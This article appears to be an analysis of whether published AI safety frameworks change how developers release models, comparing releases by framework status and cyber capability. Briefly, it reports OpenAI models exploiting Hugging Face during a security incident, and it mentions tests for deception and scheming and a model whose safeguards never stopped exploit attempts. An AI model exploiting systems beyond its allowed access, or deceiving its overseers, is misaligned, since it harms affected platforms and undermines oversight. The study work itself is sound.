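# Comparing AI developers with and without safety frameworks to estimate what untested releases look like

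## Why compare developers with and without safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which results it considers too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and nine other companies had published one by December 2025. Other developers, including some with very capable models, had not. Comparing the two groups is one way to find out whether these policies change what developers release.

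Observing a single developer can't show whether its tests for dangerous capabilities affect its launches, because nobody sees the launch that would have taken place without the tests. The developer may have made the release, or its terms, depend on the results (evaluation gating), or it may have already decided to launch and run tests that would not have changed the decision (ratification). Outsiders see much the same tests, report and launch in either case. The proposed remedy is to use releases from developers that publish no testing policy as a rough picture of launches without gating.

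### The parts of a framework

A typical framework links a threat, a test, a capability threshold and a response. The threat is a way a model could contribute to severe harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the most common threats are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The test measures whether a model has the abilities the threat requires. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer has promised to respond, by strengthening safeguards or halting. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a released model, such as trained refusals, filters or account checks.

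OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra, where the threat was cyberattack. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of two cyber thresholds in its framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only the lower threshold, High. OpenAI tightened security, widened monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

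The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes two thresholds that a developer applies in sequence. The developer first judges whether the model has abilities that could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection. If so, it judges whether the model is acceptable to deploy with the protection in place. The developer makes both judgements itself, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating the second before release. A company that has already decided to launch can therefore announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold, add some safeguards, and declare the remaining risk acceptable.

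Frameworks also differ in how strictly they gate releases. Meta's policy is not to release a model that reaches its High level, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a model at High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. METR counts nine of the twelve policies as having capability thresholds and nine as having conditions for halting a deployment, but only eight as having both. Cohere's and NVIDIA's have neither, though all twelve describe safeguards. A company can therefore have a framework without strictly committing to gate releases on evaluations, and a comparison that treats all twelve alike will dilute any effect of the stricter ones.

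### Where frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that Anthropic had worked on the policy with METR, which published a broader proposal for such policies later that month. The UK government, which was preparing an AI safety summit for 1 and 2 November, encouraged developers in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI's framework followed in December. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. The aim was to prepare for risks that did not yet exist when the company wrote the policy and language models were little more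 than chat interfaces.

The idea became an international pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is not legally binding. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment, set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay within them. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

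Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. More than half of the twelve announced theirs that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), so most of these companies have only a short record of releases under a framework. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. These companies are natural candidates for a comparison because they made the same promise as the others but published no framework. Signing is a poor guide to conduct, since xAI also signed but launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

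### What a single launch cannot show

Two news articles gave opposite impressions of the Astra release within a week. On 1 September, Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that a broad release was coming but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power, which looks as if safety testing had restricted the release. Three days later, the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, described the company as releasing the model "anyway", which suggests that no test was going to stop the launch. The dates do not show which impression is right, because OpenAI's first warning, in August, named no launch date. The second article appeared four weeks after that warning, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether those weeks were a delay.

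OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works through rewards, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. But OpenAI gave two main reasons: the Astra result and a recent security incident in which other AI models at OpenAI had exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Even a company with no framework might well have paused to tighten its security after such an incident.

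We cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same release without evaluation gating. Similarly, when someone pays for a survey of a house, reads it and buys the house, nobody can observe what she would have done without the survey. The next best thing is to use people who bought similar houses without a survey as a comparison group.

Suppose that purchases with a survey take twelve weeks on average and purchases without one take nine. It would be a mistake to conclude that surveys cost three weeks. People order surveys more often for old houses, and old houses may also have tangled paperwork that slows the sale. The age of the house is then a confounder, something that affects both whether the buyer orders a survey and how long the purchase takes. If age accounts for two of the three weeks, the survey accounts for one:

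observed difference = effect of the survey + difference that would have existed anyway

The comparison group is the AI developers, or the individual releases, without a safety framework. A confounder is anything that affects both whether a developer has a framework and how it releases models, such as its size, country or business model. For example, some companies build their reputation by giving away open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the developer cannot withdraw them. Such a company may see little use in a framework. It also cannot check the account of everyone who runs a copy, but the lack of a framework is not the cause.

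House buyers can also affect one another. If most buyers in a town send a surveyor, sellers may mend their roofs before putting a house on the market, and buyers who skip the survey get sound roofs too. A comparison would then show no difference between the two groups, even though surveys are the reason the roofs are sound. Interference of this kind occurs when one developer's framework changes how other developers release models, and it may well be happening. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since built filters like its own against biological weapons misuse. If these practices spread to developers without a framework, the measured difference shrinks.

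A developer's release without safeguards can also lower the standard that a rival with a safety framework applies to itself. This can happen because some developers judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this approach can lead to gradual "risk creep".

A developer without a framework may still test its models in private. Government bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test models. The comparison group therefore consists of releases without a published commitment to act on test results, which is a weaker condition than being untested.

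### What each hypothesis predicts

If evaluation gating matters, its effects should appear when a model nears a capability threshold, and in things that outsiders can check. One of these is the access tier, the level of access a developer grants, which ranges from selected partners to the general public to freely downloadable weights.

| What to compare | If gating changes releases | If testing only ratifies |
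|---|---|---|
| Timing | Releases slow down near a threshold | Similar models take about as long with and without a framework |
| Safeguards | The developer adds protection against the specific hazard it tested for | Similar models carry similar protection |
| Access | The developer narrows the access tier or holds back the risky ability | Similar models reach similar users on similar terms |

The condition about thresholds helps separate the effect of testing from other differences between companies. A large, cautious company may be slow to release every model, so a gap between its average pace and a rival's would be weak evidence about testing. If the same company slows down only when a model scores high on cyber tests, and the safeguards it adds are aimed at cyberattack, then its size and caution are much less convincing explanations.

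It is hard to tell when a model is near a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. The most practical marker is therefore a developer's own statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made such statements about biological weapons that year and strengthened their safeguards. If gating has visible effects, they should appear in those releases.

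Late safety documentation also suggests that a developer did not make its release depend on test results. Developers report a model's tests, limits and safeguards in a model card or system card, and the documentation lag is the number of days between the public release and the publication of the safety results. A developer that gates its releases on these results must have them before launch, so it has little reason to publish them weeks later. A short lag is weaker evidence that a developer does gate its releases, because a company can finish its report on time and still ignore it.

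Some evidence already supports each hypothesis, but none of it is decisive. Anthropic states that its policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, and cites the filters it built to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, which has been in force since May 2025. This claim is specific enough to check against other companies' releases. But Anthropic has the most interest in the policy having worked, and it can only guess what it would have built without the policy.

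The case for ratification rests mainly on the wording of the policies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests evaluations but does not require them, and that it allows the chief executive to deploy dangerous capabilities on his own authority, especially if other developers do so. A personal post on the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. These clauses show that a company could launch a model regardless of its test results, but finding out whether companies do so requires looking at their releases.

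A framework may affect some outcomes and not others, so it makes sense to judge timing, safeguards and access separately. It might leave the launch date unchanged but change who gets the riskiest abilities, which is one plausible reading of Astra. A finding that releases look alike deserves more suspicion than a finding that they differ near a threshold. Releases could look alike because frameworks only ratify what developers would have done anyway, but also because of interference between the groups, private testing by the comparison group, or too few releases to detect a difference.

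No published study appears to have directly estimated how frameworks affect releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers a similar subject, but it scores the policies against a set of criteria and does not examine what the companies launched. Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain. They write that there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists. Anyone making the comparison has to assemble it from launch dates, system cards, terms of access and the policies.

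## Deciding which developers count as having no framework

Developers can fall short of evaluation gating in several ways. Some publish no policy. Others publish one and then release a model without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities, or report tests without stating what they decided as a result. Putting them all in one group called "no framework" mixes companies that never promised anything with companies that made a promise and may not have kept it. It is safer to code four conditions separately:

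- No policy: the developer had not published a safety framework by the date of the release.
- Policy without tests: the developer had a framework but published no dangerous-capability results for that model.
- Tests without a decision: the developer published results but did not state what level of risk they implied under its policy.
- Tests with a decision: the developer published results, judged them against its policy, and stated the conclusion.

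Evaluation gating is only visible from outside under "tests with a decision", and even those tests may be ratification.

The code should apply to each release rather than to the company, because a company can move between conditions within days. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests and found the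 update safe. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with a separate model card. The Deep Think update therefore counts as "policy without tests", and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "tests with a decision".

### Coding nine developers

The most convenient source for a first pass is the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its risk-assessment sheets cover one flagship model from each of nine developers and list which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for and what it concluded. The table below applies the four conditions to those sheets.

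| Developer and model | Published policy | Dangerous-capability tests | Stated risk decision | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Reported | Needs strong safeguards for biology and chemistry | Tests with a decision |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Reported | High in biology and cyber, below Critical | Tests with a decision |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Reported | Below all capability thresholds, but at an early-warning level in cyber | Tests with a decision |
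| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Reported | High in biology and chemistry, reduced to moderate or lower by safeguards | Tests with a decision |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Reported | None: no risk tier | Tests without a decision |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | Mentioned, without details | None | No policy |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | None reported | None | No policy |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | None reported | None | No policy |
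| Mistral, Large 3 | No | None reported | None | No policy |

None of the nine flagships falls under "policy without tests". Such cases seem to be mainly updates and lesser models, which an index of flagships leaves out.

Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, is the hardest of the nine to classify. The index credits it with releasing the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but the Future of Life Institute found no details of those evaluations. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of the model's ability. This rule is sensible because developers advertise high scores on coding and hacking benchmarks, and a score is relevant to gating only if the developer uses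 it to judge whether the model is safe to release.

A single code per release can also hide differences between hazards. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 for cyber capabilities, assessed the overall cyber risk and experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, but the index lists decisions under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as "not applicable" in that domain. For biology, Anthropic concluded under the policy that the model needed safeguards at least as strong as its existing standard. Someone comparing cyber safeguards across companies might therefore code Opus 4.7 as "tests without a decision", while someone comparing biological safeguards would code it as "tests with a decision". xAI's card for Grok 4.1 has no tests for automated AI research, which the four companies above it in the table all assessed.

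It also matters which version of the model the developer tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that went through the final round of evaluations. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after that round, though it described the changes. For details of its methods, it referred readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Changing a model after testing isn't necessarily a failing, but it makes the test results weaker evidence about the released model.

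All these entries rely on the companies' own disclosures. The index found no mention of any of the nine commissioning an independent review of its dangerous-capability evaluations. The Future of Life Institute warns that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they reveal, so "None reported" in the table does not show that a company did nothing.

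### The wrong flagship

Codes copied from an index can be out of date, as the xAI row shows. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 but used Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025. According to the index, that card specified no external testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports more testing. xAI ran an automated audit in which another system constructs scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, and it gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to check for deception and scheming.

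The newer card would change the entry for external testing but probably not the overall code. xAI tested dual-use abilities, which have both harmful and legitimate uses, "in accordance with" its framework. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4.20 scored 54%, against a human baseline of 22%. xAI still assigned no risk tier. It said the model's safeguards were appropriate for "its capability threshold" but didn't specify the threshold or say whether the model had reached it.

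Grok 4.20 is a borderline case, however, because xAI also reported adding filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge "in response to these results". Adding a safeguard because of a test result is part of gating, even if no written rule required it. A strict coder would keep the release under "tests without a decision" because xAI did not judge the results against a stated threshold, while a lenient coder would move it to a higher category. A practical solution is to choose one rule before looking at the outcomes, then repeat the comparison under the other. If the result depends on how one xAI release is classified, it is too fragile to report as a finding about frameworks.

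Similar problems arise with the other developers. The index used Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, although the company had a more capable model, Claude Mythos, that it had judged too risky to release without tight restrictions. Mythos is arguably more informative for a study of gating. Codes should come from the release-day version of the system card for the exact model being compared.

### No policy does not mean no testing

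A company that tests in private may want to keep its methods from competitors, or may think the results themselves are dangerous. Google has a framework, but it has cited results from additional tests of Deep Think without publishing them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the government evaluators CAISI and UK AISI also prefer to keep some of their full findings internal.

If developers with no policy test privately, the comparison will underestimate how much gating delays launches. For example, one might run its own biological tests, find a problem, and delay the launch by a month to fix it. The comparison would count that month as normal for an ungated release. Its estimate is therefore closer to the effect of publicly committing to a policy than to the effect of testing.

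Chinese developers need separate treatment because they face required checks before release, though not the ones that safety frameworks describe. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding national rules require providers of generative AI services to file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments before deployment. The rules also cover the labelling of AI-generated content, records of where training data came from, and which requests a model should refuse. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is not binding on its own, but regulators refer to it when judging compliance, so companies treat it as a requirement. Breaking the rules can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores, suspension of the service or loss of a licence.

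These checks mainly concern content and data. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, or that defines how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities of concern, but the evaluation it would require covers only cyberattack. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document, recommends regular testing for loss of control and mentions nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge, but it creates no legal obligations.

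Chinese releases are therefore poor examples of launches with no pre-release requirements. The filing process may slow the comparison group's releases, which would hide a delay caused by safety frameworks elsewhere. Chinese models may also refuse some requests because the law requires it. A difference in safeguards against biological misuse is easier to interpret, since Chinese rules do not explicitly require such safeguards.

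Chinese companies may also have less reason to publish voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute suggests that few do so partly because regulatory expectations differ in China, and that Chinese companies often follow draft rules early to stay on good terms with regulators. Lacking a policy is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness for a Chinese company than for an American one.

### A policy may bind very little

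The opposite error is to assume that every developer with a framework gates its releases. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations from the policy. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores are only partly due to criteria that ask for things no AI developer does.

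Some of the weaknesses directly affect gating. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that policies often don't make clear who has the final say. If a threshold has no measurable condition, an outsider cannot tell whether a test result crossed it, and so cannot tell whether the company followed its own policy.

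Stelling and colleagues scored written policies, and they acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, so a company with a vague policy may still gate its releases. The scores are also a rough measure of how strictly companies gate releases, because many points depend on audits, board oversight and risk culture, which may have little influence on any single launch. Several companies have also revised their policies since they were scored. METR's narrower count, based on whether a policy has capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, is closer to what the comparison needs.

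*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* grades the framework's clauses by how strongly they push someone to act, from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". The most relevant clauses concern the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the group's members, can reject its recommendations, and can make decisions without it. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, but the paper does not count this as a firm constraint.

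The analysis rests partly on the argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and so cannot compel anyone to run an evaluation. Almost any voluntary policy would fail by that standard, including ones that companies follow faithfully, so the method is better at finding escape clauses than at separating strict frameworks from loose ones.

Such flexibility can matter in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that label. Gallagher argues that the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous, and that those safeguards only applied if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust test for. Two outside commentators,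 Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before launch. GPT-5.3-Codex still counts as "tests with a decision", since that code doesn't cover whether a developer followed its own policy.

### How new laws shrink the comparison group

Until the end of 2025, American developers could choose whether to have a safety framework. California's SB 53 then made one mandatory for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

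SB 53 has two tiers of frontier developer. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must write, publish and comply with a framework. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results no later than the day it deploys a new model. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

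Of the four conditions, the law rules out "no policy" and "policy without tests" for large developers, but it does not clearly require "tests with a decision". The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy, but it need not contain any particular threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Prompt publication also becomes weaker evidence of gating, because a large developer now has to publish its results by launch day whether or not they influenced the launch.

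The law has also made it harder to identify a company's policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic is legally bound only by vague commitments, while its more detailed ones remain voluntary. A coder should record both documents and note which one the system card cites for the release decision.

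New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk-management step, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The definitions don't depend on where the company has its headquarters, so a large Chinese or European developer that offers a big enough model there could be covered.

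It may be hard to tell which foreign developers these laws cover, because outsiders often do not know how much computing power went into a model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify that the law's definitions apply to a company.

Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office and evaluate their models with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. But as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, the EU requires disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires it on the developer's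 website. A developer could therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen. Mistral, which is based in Paris, is an obvious candidate, so its "no policy" code means only that it has not published one.

These rules could change again. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. But Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028 to check whether they comply with their frameworks. These audits would provide better evidence on gating than anything now public.

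### Who is left

Of the nine developers in the index, only DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral still have no published framework. METR's undated list of companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework adds 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung are judgement calls, because IBM has summarised its existing AI governance without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. American developers below the revenue threshold can also still lack a framework, though probably few companies that small can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Releases from before 2026 may also come from American companies without a framework, since the law did not yet require one.

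The law also changes what having a framework indicates about a company. Before 2026, a company that published one may already have been more cautious, so differences between companies with and without frameworks could reflect that caution rather than the frameworks themselves. A company that adopts one because the law requires it has not shown the same caution, but it is by definition large and rich.

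A more serious problem is that the two groups also differ by country. Of the nine developers, the five with a framework all belong to American companies, and the four without one are all Chinese or French. Any difference between the groups could come from national law, access to chips or business customs just as easily as from the frameworks. Comparing xAI with the other four American developers avoids this problem, since all five have policies and only xAI states no risk decision, but it leaves a single company in one of the groups.

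## Choosing releases of similar capability to compare

Company-wide averages hide the effect of a gate because one company releases models of very different ability. In July 2026, OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of ability. Eleven months earlier, it had released gpt-oss, a much weaker open-weight model. Suppose a framework delays a launch by 30 days only when the model is near a capability threshold. If one in six launches involves such a model, the company's average delay is five days, which ordinary variation in schedules would easily hide.

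Comparing individual releases is therefore better, though releases from one company are not independent. The same executives, lawyers and safety staff handle all of OpenAI's launches, so twenty OpenAI launches are more like repeated observations of one company than separate experiments.

Capability is the first thing to match. A model well below every threshold would pass a gate, so its launch looks the same with or without a framework. If we compare a weak ungated model with a weak gated one, we will find almost no difference, even if gates work. If we compare the weak ungated model with a gated model near a threshold, we may find a large difference, but the framework may not be the cause, because almost any developer might take more care with the more dangerous model.

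### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the choice of test

How capable a model looks depends heavily on who tests it. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put this open-weight Chinese model about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months, which would make the model about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI's estimate is the better one to use because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on those two.

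To turn nine benchmarks into one measure of ability, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's probability of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reported abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Given its 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. The trend lines for leading US and Chinese models are roughly eight months apart.

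This overall score gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A capability threshold, however, concerns one hazard. DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of CAISI's cyber tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%.

The same launch can therefore be useful for studying one gate but not another. OpenAI first classified a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months after it released GPT-5. A model at GPT-5's level would probably have passed OpenAI's cyber gate, so we can learn almost nothing about cyber gating from DeepSeek's decision to launch V4. The launch may be more useful for studying biology gates, because the leading US developers were already saying in 2025 that they could not rule out dangerous biological abilities in their models,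 and V4 is close to later US models in general science. However, science exams are a poor measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and none of CAISI's nine benchmarks tested that.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that was not among the twelve with a published framework in December 2025, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The model looked almost level with the best American ones. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave it 57 on the benchmarking firm's general index, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

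The results of cyberattack tests were very different. A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their first test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns credit for each stage, from crashing the engine to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

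| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's article on the assessment, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, gives the exact ExploitBench percentages. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in this testing.

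The institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for matching, because a developer first needs to know what a model could do without protection. But the public versions have safeguards, so the table does not show what an attacker can obtain. A member of the public might get more help with an exploit from Kimi K3 than from a stronger US model.

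The results are preliminary. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalise actions that would set off alarms. These limits make it hard to say how dangerous Kimi K3 is in practice, but the gaps of 44 percentage points on one test and 11.5 steps on the other are still too large to treat it and the leading US models as equally capable in cyber.

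The Decoder suggests that a model could do so well in general and so poorly at cyberattack because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattack, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of it. If this explanation is right, other distilled models will have the same weakness, and matching releases on general benchmarks will keep pairing them with US models that are much more dangerous.

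Kimi K3 may still have reached OpenAI's lower threshold, High. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable on short cyber tasks to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity, and Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on both tests in the joint assessment. OpenAI's framework would therefore probably have required safeguards for a model like Kimi K3, which makes its launch relevant to gating at High. But Kimi K3 failed to build a complete exploit even for known flaws, let alone unknown ones, so its launch is not relevant to gating at Critical. None of the ungated releases considered here comes close to Critical, so they provide no evidence of how a developer without a framework would launch such a model.

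### Matching by date or by level

One way to pair releases is by date, which would match Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developers faced the same competitors that month and could draw on the same public knowledge about attacks and safeguards. But the joint assessment showed that models launched in the same week can differ greatly in the relevant ability.

The alternative is to pair a lagging model with a US model of similar capability released some months earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the simulated network attack, close to Kimi K3's 17. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, about five months before Kimi K3. The table lists several such pairs.

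| Release | Basis of the match | Equally capable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own benchmarks | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
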